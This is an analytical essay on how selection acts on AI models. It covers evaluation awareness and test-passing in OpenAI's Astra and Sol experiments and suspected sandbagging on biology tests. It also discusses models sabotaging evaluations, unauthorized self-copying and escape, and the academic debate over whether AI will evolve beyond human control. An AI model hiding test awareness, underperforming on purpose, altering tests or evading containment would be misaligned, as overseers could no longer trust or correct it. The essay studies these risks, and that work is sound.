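OpenAI built its tests of refused commands and access errors after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have trained on them. But the report on GPT-6.1 Terra lists tests with the same names. OpenAI updated some of its tests in September, which helps, but by the time later models are tested, developers have seen how earlier ones failed. Even if nobody trains a model directly on a test, people who know what it measures can choose training methods that raise the score.

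OpenAI also tried something close to an unannounced test. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, restored the earlier conversation, and had Astra and Sol each carry out the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 percent of cases and in Sol's in 2.8 percent. This could have made Astra's lower count misleading, but Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags after OpenAI excluded the cases where it appeared in either model's reasoning.

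The comparison is good evidence against the simplest worry, that Astra behaved better only when it said it was being tested. It can't rule out that Astra recognized tests without saying so. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The card for GPT-6.2 reports more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 showed. If models that recognize tests do better on them, and developers keep building on whichever models do best, selection would push in this direction. But greater general ability could produce the same trend without any selection for passing tests, because recognizing a test depends partly on noticing details.

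Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, since a model that does badly on them may face fewer restrictions. Outside reviewers disagreed about GPT-6.2's knowledge of biology. OpenAI's harder tests showed little progress, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model detected it was being evaluated and underperformed on some of the tests, deliberately or not. The tests may also have measured different skills. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology anyway, so a low score would not have reduced its restrictions much.

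A developer can weaken a test even if the model does nothing to evade it. If each version of a harmful model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer who keeps testing slightly different versions has a 65 percent chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know how many versions failed as well as how the released version performed.

### Filters outside the company

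Several outside institutions could act on a model that its developer has passed, but few seem to have done so.

The European Union has the broadest legal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. No forced withdrawal under these powers appears to have been publicly reported. Companies may have changed models during development because they expected enforcement, but such changes are hard to detect from outside.

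Laws that predate AI-specific regulation have changed AI products. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on ChatGPT's use of personal data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about a month. ChatGPT returned with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, changes that affected the service around the model more than the model itself.

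The US government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on security grounds, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, a Greek report that draws on the *Financial Times*. This is the clearest case from 2026 of a state affecting how many copies of a model run. The Fable line continued despite the restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in early September, and by November thezvi was comparing GPT-6.2 with Fable 5.2.

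Illinois has taken another approach with a law on audits. An auditor's report leads to a model's removal only if a developer, regulator or customer acts on it. The report could still have a large effect by showing buyers a difference between models that they couldn't see before, as an error rate listed in a directory does. There seems to be no public case yet of an Illinois audit leading a developer to withdraw or change a model.

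Insurers could select for careful agents by charging more to cover careless ones. Suppose a careless agent has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a loss of $1 million, and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance. Their expected losses are $10,000 and $1,000 a year. If each earns its owner $5,000 a year before insurance, a premium that covers the expected loss makes the careless agent unprofitable and leaves the careful one profitable. But an insurer that can't tell them apart, and covers equal numbers of both, has to charge at least $5,500, which makes both unprofitable. Insurers therefore need the kind of evidence that audits and incident records supply. An insurer can also decline to cover AI at all. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but an exclusion that applies to every agent doesn't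 favour careful ones.

Large buyers can select among models by refusing to buy some of them. According to a September headline in Asianet Newsable, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A developer can lose customers because of such a label, but the effect on selection depends on the buyer's objection. A ministry that rejects suppliers with poor security favours secure models, which could make agents safer. If it instead rejects suppliers that limit how it may use their models, it favours models without those limits, which could remove a safeguard. Either policy might appear in a contract as a condition about reliability.

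These filters also act on different units. An insurer may set a premium for a single agent, a buyer may exclude a whole company, and a recall order applies to a model. If a buyer excludes a company because of one bad model, the company's good models lose sales too. After a recall that covers only the model, the company can still use the same recipe to train the next one.

### A test for whether a system can evolve

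Most of these institutions judge one model at a time. In their *PNAS* letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators should also ask whether a system contains "a functional evolutionary loop". Their letter responds to a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people control copying, from an open ecosystem. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but hard to enforce until someone can measure when a system has moved from one towards the other.

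They propose that an assessment cover at least five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
2. Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist in a form that later versions inherit.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
4. Something creates selection pressure, such as rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance or the avoidance of controls.
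5. The system can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

The first four properties closely match the conditions for selection, with copying listed separately. The fifth concerns how far the effects could spread. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory might have only the fourth, because users can abandon it for another. A coding agent that starts helpers, keeps notes for its successors, rewrites its tools and competes for jobs could have all five.

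Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models, deployment settings, and the reward models that score answers during training. These records could show whether GPT-6.2 descends from GPT-6.1. If a developer discovered late that one agent's prompt contained an unsafe instruction, it could use the records to find and correct every agent that inherited the prompt, instead of waiting for each to fail. With data on how many copies each variant left, a regulator could also use the Price equation to estimate whether the instruction had spread through selection or through editing.

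Release would then require that agents cannot obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, that each variant carries a signature an authority can revoke, and that agents run in isolated environments with independent logs of risky tool use. Developers would also have to specify shutdown tests in advance and show that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

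The proposal is useful mainly because it draws attention to the whole arrangement of prompts, memory and tools. A model could pass every test of deception while a deceptive note spreads through the memories of the agents that run on it. But Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds without giving any numbers. They don't say how much copying or inheritance is enough, how the five properties combine, or whether an ordinary company with a few dozen self-editing agents would need the same controls as a major developer. They present no data and no trial of the assessment. Some of the release conditions, such as isolation, would rule out agents that need open access to the web to be useful.

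Continual Harness, a system cited as an example of urgency, lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills, helpers and memory during a single run. This shows how easily variation and inheritance can arise, but it may not show selection, because one agent that improves its own notes may only be learning. An assessor would have to check whether alternative notes compete and whether some are copied more than others.

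Developers also have to keep honest records. A developer that wants to hide a model's ancestry could leave out a merge or describe a copied prompt as new. An auditor could catch the cruder cases by comparing two models' weights, but a model trained on another's outputs is harder to trace.

### How those under judgement influence the judge

Auditors need clients, so the companies they judge may also be selecting them. Suppose strict and lenient auditors each start with half the clients. Strict auditors fail 20 percent of their clients every year, and the companies that fail move to lenient auditors, who pass everyone. The strict auditors' share of clients drops to 40 percent after one year and about 16 percent after five. This can happen without bribes, even if every auditor sincerely believes in its own standard.

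Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

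The result suggests that auditors' independence can depend on who assigns and pays them, as well as on their character. This finding may transfer imperfectly to AI, because repeating an AI test can require more help from the company being audited. A second inspector can measure a factory's chimney smoke with little help from the factory, but someone repeating an AI test may need the developer's computers, the exact version of the model and its hidden reasoning. A developer that controls this access can favour cooperative auditors even if a regulator pays them. There may also be so few qualified auditors that assigning them randomly makes little difference.

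A company's internal evaluators depend on it even more directly. Jain described safety and alignment as involving "a trade-off", and the people who make that trade-off work for a business that gains from releasing models. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 came out while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. This doesn't establish that money influenced the decision. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1, giving up a planned launch shortly before its developer conference, which suggests that internal evaluators don't always give way. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to publish, so outsiders have to rely on its account of how far short the model fell.

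Models could influence their evaluators as well. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI. In the passages of its system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could alter test code or results, produce unsuitable training data, or mislead researchers about experiments. These actions might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, yet weaken the tests that later models must pass. OpenAI presents this as a threat to prepare for and does not claim that it has happened.

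Like any influence over a judge, such sabotage would spread by selection only if it benefited the model's own lineage more than others. That could happen if the altered test favoured models similar to the one that altered it, or if the model graded candidates trained partly on its own outputs. Even without sabotage, language models' preference for their own style could give related models a smaller advantage. Developers could reduce both risks by having people and unrelated models regrade a random sample of results, and by keeping some tests that no candidate model has helped to write.

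## The dispute over whether AI evolution will stay under human control

Audits, insurance and retesting depend on people still deciding which agents get copied. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition would gradually take this decision away from them. Philosophers and biologists have debated his claim since, most recently in the journal *PNAS* in July 2026.

### Hendrycks's argument

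The case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many different AI agents, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will push them to loosen safety measures and let AI agents make more decisions, so human intentions will matter less to which agents spread.
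3. Selection under these conditions tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate will not lead AI agents to cooperate with people.
5. The most influential agents will therefore probably be selfish, and people may lose control once these agents are more capable than they are.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors if its developer reuses their architecture, data and training environments. Hendrycks concludes that evolution is certain to happen and that only its intensity is uncertain. He expects strong pressure if agents adapt quickly, if they are numerous and varied, or if companies and countries compete hard. But the direction of the pressure is as uncertain as its intensity. For example, a market that fines errors and one that charges for words can both select strongly, but for opposite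 kinds of agent.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition weakens control. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Deep learning then replaced such programs because it performed better, although its workings are much harder to understand. Hendrycks expects companies to give up supervision for similar reasons. If an AI has written good advertisements for a year, its owner might stop checking them, and later give it a bank account and the power to hire. The history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but the advertising example is hypothetical.

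Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. He compares an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so he expects it to do better.

Suppose each agent does one job per round and normally leaves one copy. In one job out of twenty, an illegal shortcut is available, and an agent that takes it leaves two copies if nobody notices and none if somebody does. If nobody notices, agents that take shortcuts have a fitness of 1.05 and grow from 10 to 56 percent of the population in fifty rounds. If people catch them half the time, they have no advantage. If people catch them 80 percent of the time, their fitness is 0.97 and their share falls to 2.4 percent over the same period. The argument therefore depends on how well people detect misbehaviour, and Hendrycks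 expects detection to become harder as agents come to know more than the people who check them.

He also doubts that cooperation between humans and AI would last. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and agents much more capable than people might gain little from human help. Kinship would lead agents to favour one another over people. Competition between groups would favour mixed groups of people and agents only if the people made those groups more effective.

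Punishment has limits too. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people hold back when they expect to be caught. An agent that held back during testing would get past an imperfect filter. It might even pass an honesty check if it wrongly believed that its plan was safe.

Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable. He recommends safety research, international cooperation to reduce competition, and withholding rights from AI systems for several decades so that people can still influence which ones spread. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating agents that would restrain any agent trying to seize power. It would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the group colluded against people.

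### Darwinian spaces

In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek and obedient breeds. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two definitions of natural selection. He uses a broad one, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection will act on AI, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on selection that nobody guides.

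Hendrycks noted that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether selection takes place, but they argue that it is decisive for which traits selection will favour.

Their framework comes from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy, whether small changes in a trait produce small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. These dimensions form a "Darwinian space" that ranges from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones, such as computer viruses that multiply without mutating, or empires that grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. An agent that spreads only because a phone maker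 installs it on every phone would be closer to the margin, because its success owes little to its own features.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the paradigm in several ways:

| | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random errors and recombination | Possibly copying errors, but also deliberate design |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Features also pass between lineages |
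| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Choice of survivors | Nobody chooses | People choose, with some foresight |

They give most weight to human choice, since even random variation can lead to very different results depending on what a breeder wants.

A population can be far from the Darwinian paradigm and still change a great deal, as in the simulated market, where people set the payment rules and a language model wrote the new prompts. Darwinian spaces help identify where an analogy with wild animals might fail, but they don't show how strong selection will be or whether the people who set the rules will like the results.

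### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. They expect developers to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful, much as owners kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed them.

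Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich would call such systems domesticated because the designers would still control how the systems reproduce.

They also consider the objection that competition will keep companies from selecting carefully, and reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers, and security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but to argue for regulation. He credits the requirement that an American agency approve new aircraft designs, and reports that deaths on US commercial flights fell 95 percent over twenty years.

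These examples show that competition can favour safety when customers or regulators notice harm and penalise companies for it. Many of an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and that engineers understand its workings less well than those of a reactor. They accept that both differences make AI harder to control, but see no reason why either would favour selfishness.

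A selfish AI might hide its motives if it understands how people select AIs. Boudry and Friederich reply that this risks making the argument circular, because it assumes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to produce. They would count such deception as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without developers selecting effectively against it.

This is a good reply to stories about scheming, but selection can favour deceptive behaviour without any motive, as it did with the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during tests.

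### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more urgent warning in *PNAS* that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends. The abstract, reprinted in part in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

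Szathmáry is known for his 1995 book with John Maynard Smith on the "major transitions" in evolution, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years. The three researchers think that evolvable AI could cause another. They worry less about when AI will match human intelligence than about when it will be complex enough to evolve further complexity, which could happen earlier.

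They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control copying. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it did among the hosts and parasites of Tierra. The breeder scenario is close to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and an AI that moves from it to the ecosystem scenario "goes feral" in their terms.

The researchers think some current methods are getting closer to the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people set the benchmarks that largely determined which of the machine's agents became parents. He is right about this system, since none of its agents controlled the rule for choosing parents.

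Evolvable AI could also adapt in ways that most animals can't. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Inheriting acquired traits is Lamarckian evolution, as when an agent leaves notes for its successors. According to Stuff, the researchers also suggest that a language model could identify the functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for them and add it to itself. The article compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from organisms other than their parents.

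Borrowing can quickly combine useful traits. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a good search tool and, independently, one in a hundred has a good memory tool. Only one agent in 10,000 has both. If every agent with one of the tools can find and copy the other, almost two in a hundred will soon have both.

Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from such borrowing. They argue that natural selection has less effect when innovations pass freely between lineages, because the lines of descent become tangled. This exchange may make AI less like a paradigm case of natural selection, but it doesn't make adaptation slower or safer. Bacteria, for example, swap genes for antibiotic resistance, which helps resistance spread.

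### Whether domestication can last

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Breeders usually select for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect their control over the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can stay in control because of their advantage in this ability.

Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that great ability in one task need not produce such a desire. It is much weaker evidence about agents that can write code and send messages, because a chess program can only choose moves.

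The sides also disagree about what happens when many people select at once. Companies may favour obedient models, but platforms that later adapt those models may favour engagement, and attackers may favour versions that evade filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that varied preferences led dog breeds to develop in many directions, and that they likewise make it less likely that every AI lineage will become selfish.

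Varied preferences protect against a trait only if some people select against it. If an agent is slightly harder to replace because it stores its owner's records in a format only it can read, its owner may keep it longer, whether they wanted an accountant, a programmer or a companion. Many owners could favour the same trait without any of them wanting it.

Boudry grants that people may breed agents for addictive or offensive traits. He attributes the harm to human motives and compares such agents to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He may be right about who is responsible, but that doesn't make the agents less harmful.

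The three researchers want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralized, absolute and complete, because they think any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI will select for variants that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Such control would be very hard to achieve, since people have already downloaded the weights of many models and can copy them privately.

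Imperfect containment can still work if each agent leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average. Suppose 1,000 agents escape, each agent runs for one round and makes three copies, and defenders remove 70 percent of the copies each round. Each agent then leaves 0.9 surviving copies on average, so about five agents remain after fifty rounds.

During this decline, the agents make about 30,000 copies. Suppose a rare mutation lets an agent and its descendants evade some of the defences, so that defenders remove only 60 percent of their copies. Each of these agents then leaves 1.2 surviving copies on average, enough for its lineage to grow. If one copy in a million has the mutation, there is only about a 3 percent chance that it will appear. If one in 10,000 has it, about three copies with the mutation will appear, and one of them may found a growing population. The researchers are right that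 resistance is a danger, but the size of the danger depends on the mutation rate and on how fast defenders remove the first resistant copies.

### The exchange of July 2026

In a short *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry called the researchers' assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended that assessment in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* on his blog.

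Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour alone, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing anything about genes. He accepts that this method carries risks. In the earlier paper, he and Friederich mentioned that domesticated crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

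Scale makes the problem worse for AI than for dogs because a model with an overlooked fault can be copied much faster than a dog can breed. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. If copies of the model then perform a million tasks a day, they will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. A system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation, which could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks that current language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceiver gains something at another's expense, even without conscious intent, as when a moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread. He argues that a deployed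 model has no such stake, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

That goes too far, because a model's conduct has affected how many copies of it ran. Users' approval helped a flattering version of GPT-4o reach the public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deceptive behaviour. The Astra case supports another of Boudry's claims, that developers tend to select against deception when they detect it. Müller and colleagues' argument about leverage doesn't depend on who is right about the word, because a false report can persuade an operator to grant an agent more access even if the agent gains nothing from lying.

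Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while all AI systems have been domesticated from the start. They replied that their comparison was about regulation. People had known the routes by which new animal diseases could reach humans, they said, and stricter rules could have constrained those routes. They claim that people knew "all conceivable routes", which Boudry doubts, since many epidemiologists had thought influenza the most likely cause of the next pandemic. But their case for regulation doesn't depend on people having known every route, because a rule that closes a few known routes can reduce the risk even if others remain.

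### Copying without a population

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close. They cite reports that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in host computers to do so without authorization. They add that this ability is not yet a result of evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

An agent that can copy itself does not necessarily start an evolving population. If it copies itself to ten computers and their owners delete all ten copies the next day, it has reproduced but left no lineage. Copies that survive would still have to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and identical copies would not meet them because the conditions require variation.

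The same test applies to the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They acted outside their developer's control, but to call them a feral population, investigators would also have to find surviving descendants that differed in how well they spread.

Boudry nevertheless thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or deliberate release, and that they would be very hard to eradicate. He expects docile AI systems to help people hunt down the feral ones, in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey.

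Boudry mentions an exception in a footnote, which is that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. This weakens the reassurance, because people who worry about AI fear precisely a species more intelligent than its rivals. He answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI as well as people. That helps only if the well-behaved systems are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and stay under control.

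### Danger without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao, writing in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026, deny that selfishness is the reason evolving AI would be dangerous. There is a good case for separating selfishness from danger. An agent could help everyone who uses it, yet have each copy of itself start two more whenever it has free computing time. It could then crowd out a hospital's other software without any tendency to favour itself over people, and the solution would be to limit copying rather than improve the agent's temperament.

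Boudry makes a similar point about viruses, which do great damage without wanting to kill anyone. If harm doesn't require selfishness, agents may be dangerous even when developers select for docility. Critics can therefore reject Hendrycks's prediction about selfishness and still share his concern about uncontrolled copying.

Selfishness might also arise without evolution. According to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry says it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. Domestication is a reply only to the evolutionary argument for selfishness.

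### What the sides still disagree about

Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such competition could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

Some of the remaining disagreements are factual. Researchers could test whether developers under commercial pressure keep rejecting deceptive models, and whether agents can keep themselves running on computers that nobody has given them. They could also measure how quickly defenders find escaped copies and look for inherited differences among those copies. The results would be better evidence of how close an ecosystem scenario is than a demonstration of copying, although Rana and Singh point out that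 nobody has yet agreed on measurable thresholds.

Other disagreements are conceptual, such as whether a market with thousands of human selectors is a large breeding programme or an ecosystem, and whether AI systems that design their own successors would still evolve by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think that highly intelligent systems would direct their own evolution, so blind selection would matter less. This seems plausible for a single system, but each of several competing systems would control only its own designs. In Harris's model, programs choose which successors to propose, and selection still determines which lineages grow. Boudry and Friederich could reasonably call this less Darwinian than the evolution of finches, but anyone predicting how the population will change would still have to study both the designs and the competition.

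The last disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of human society, they argue that policy must address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They call the threat "too grave to be left to intuition", but they also cite the agreement between their own intuitions and Hendrycks's as a reason for alarm.

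Boudry objects that this kind of precaution counts the harm from a technology but not the harm from doing without it. He blames such precaution for avoidable deaths from fossil fuels in countries that rejected nuclear power, and for delays to the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

The Rio wording is closer to Boudry's position than Müller and colleagues' use of it is, because it requires measures to be cost-effective. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened, and it is hard to put a price on the collapse of society. Under this uncertainty, a ban on releasing self-replicating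 agents is easier to justify than absolute control of all copying, because it would interfere with far fewer useful systems.
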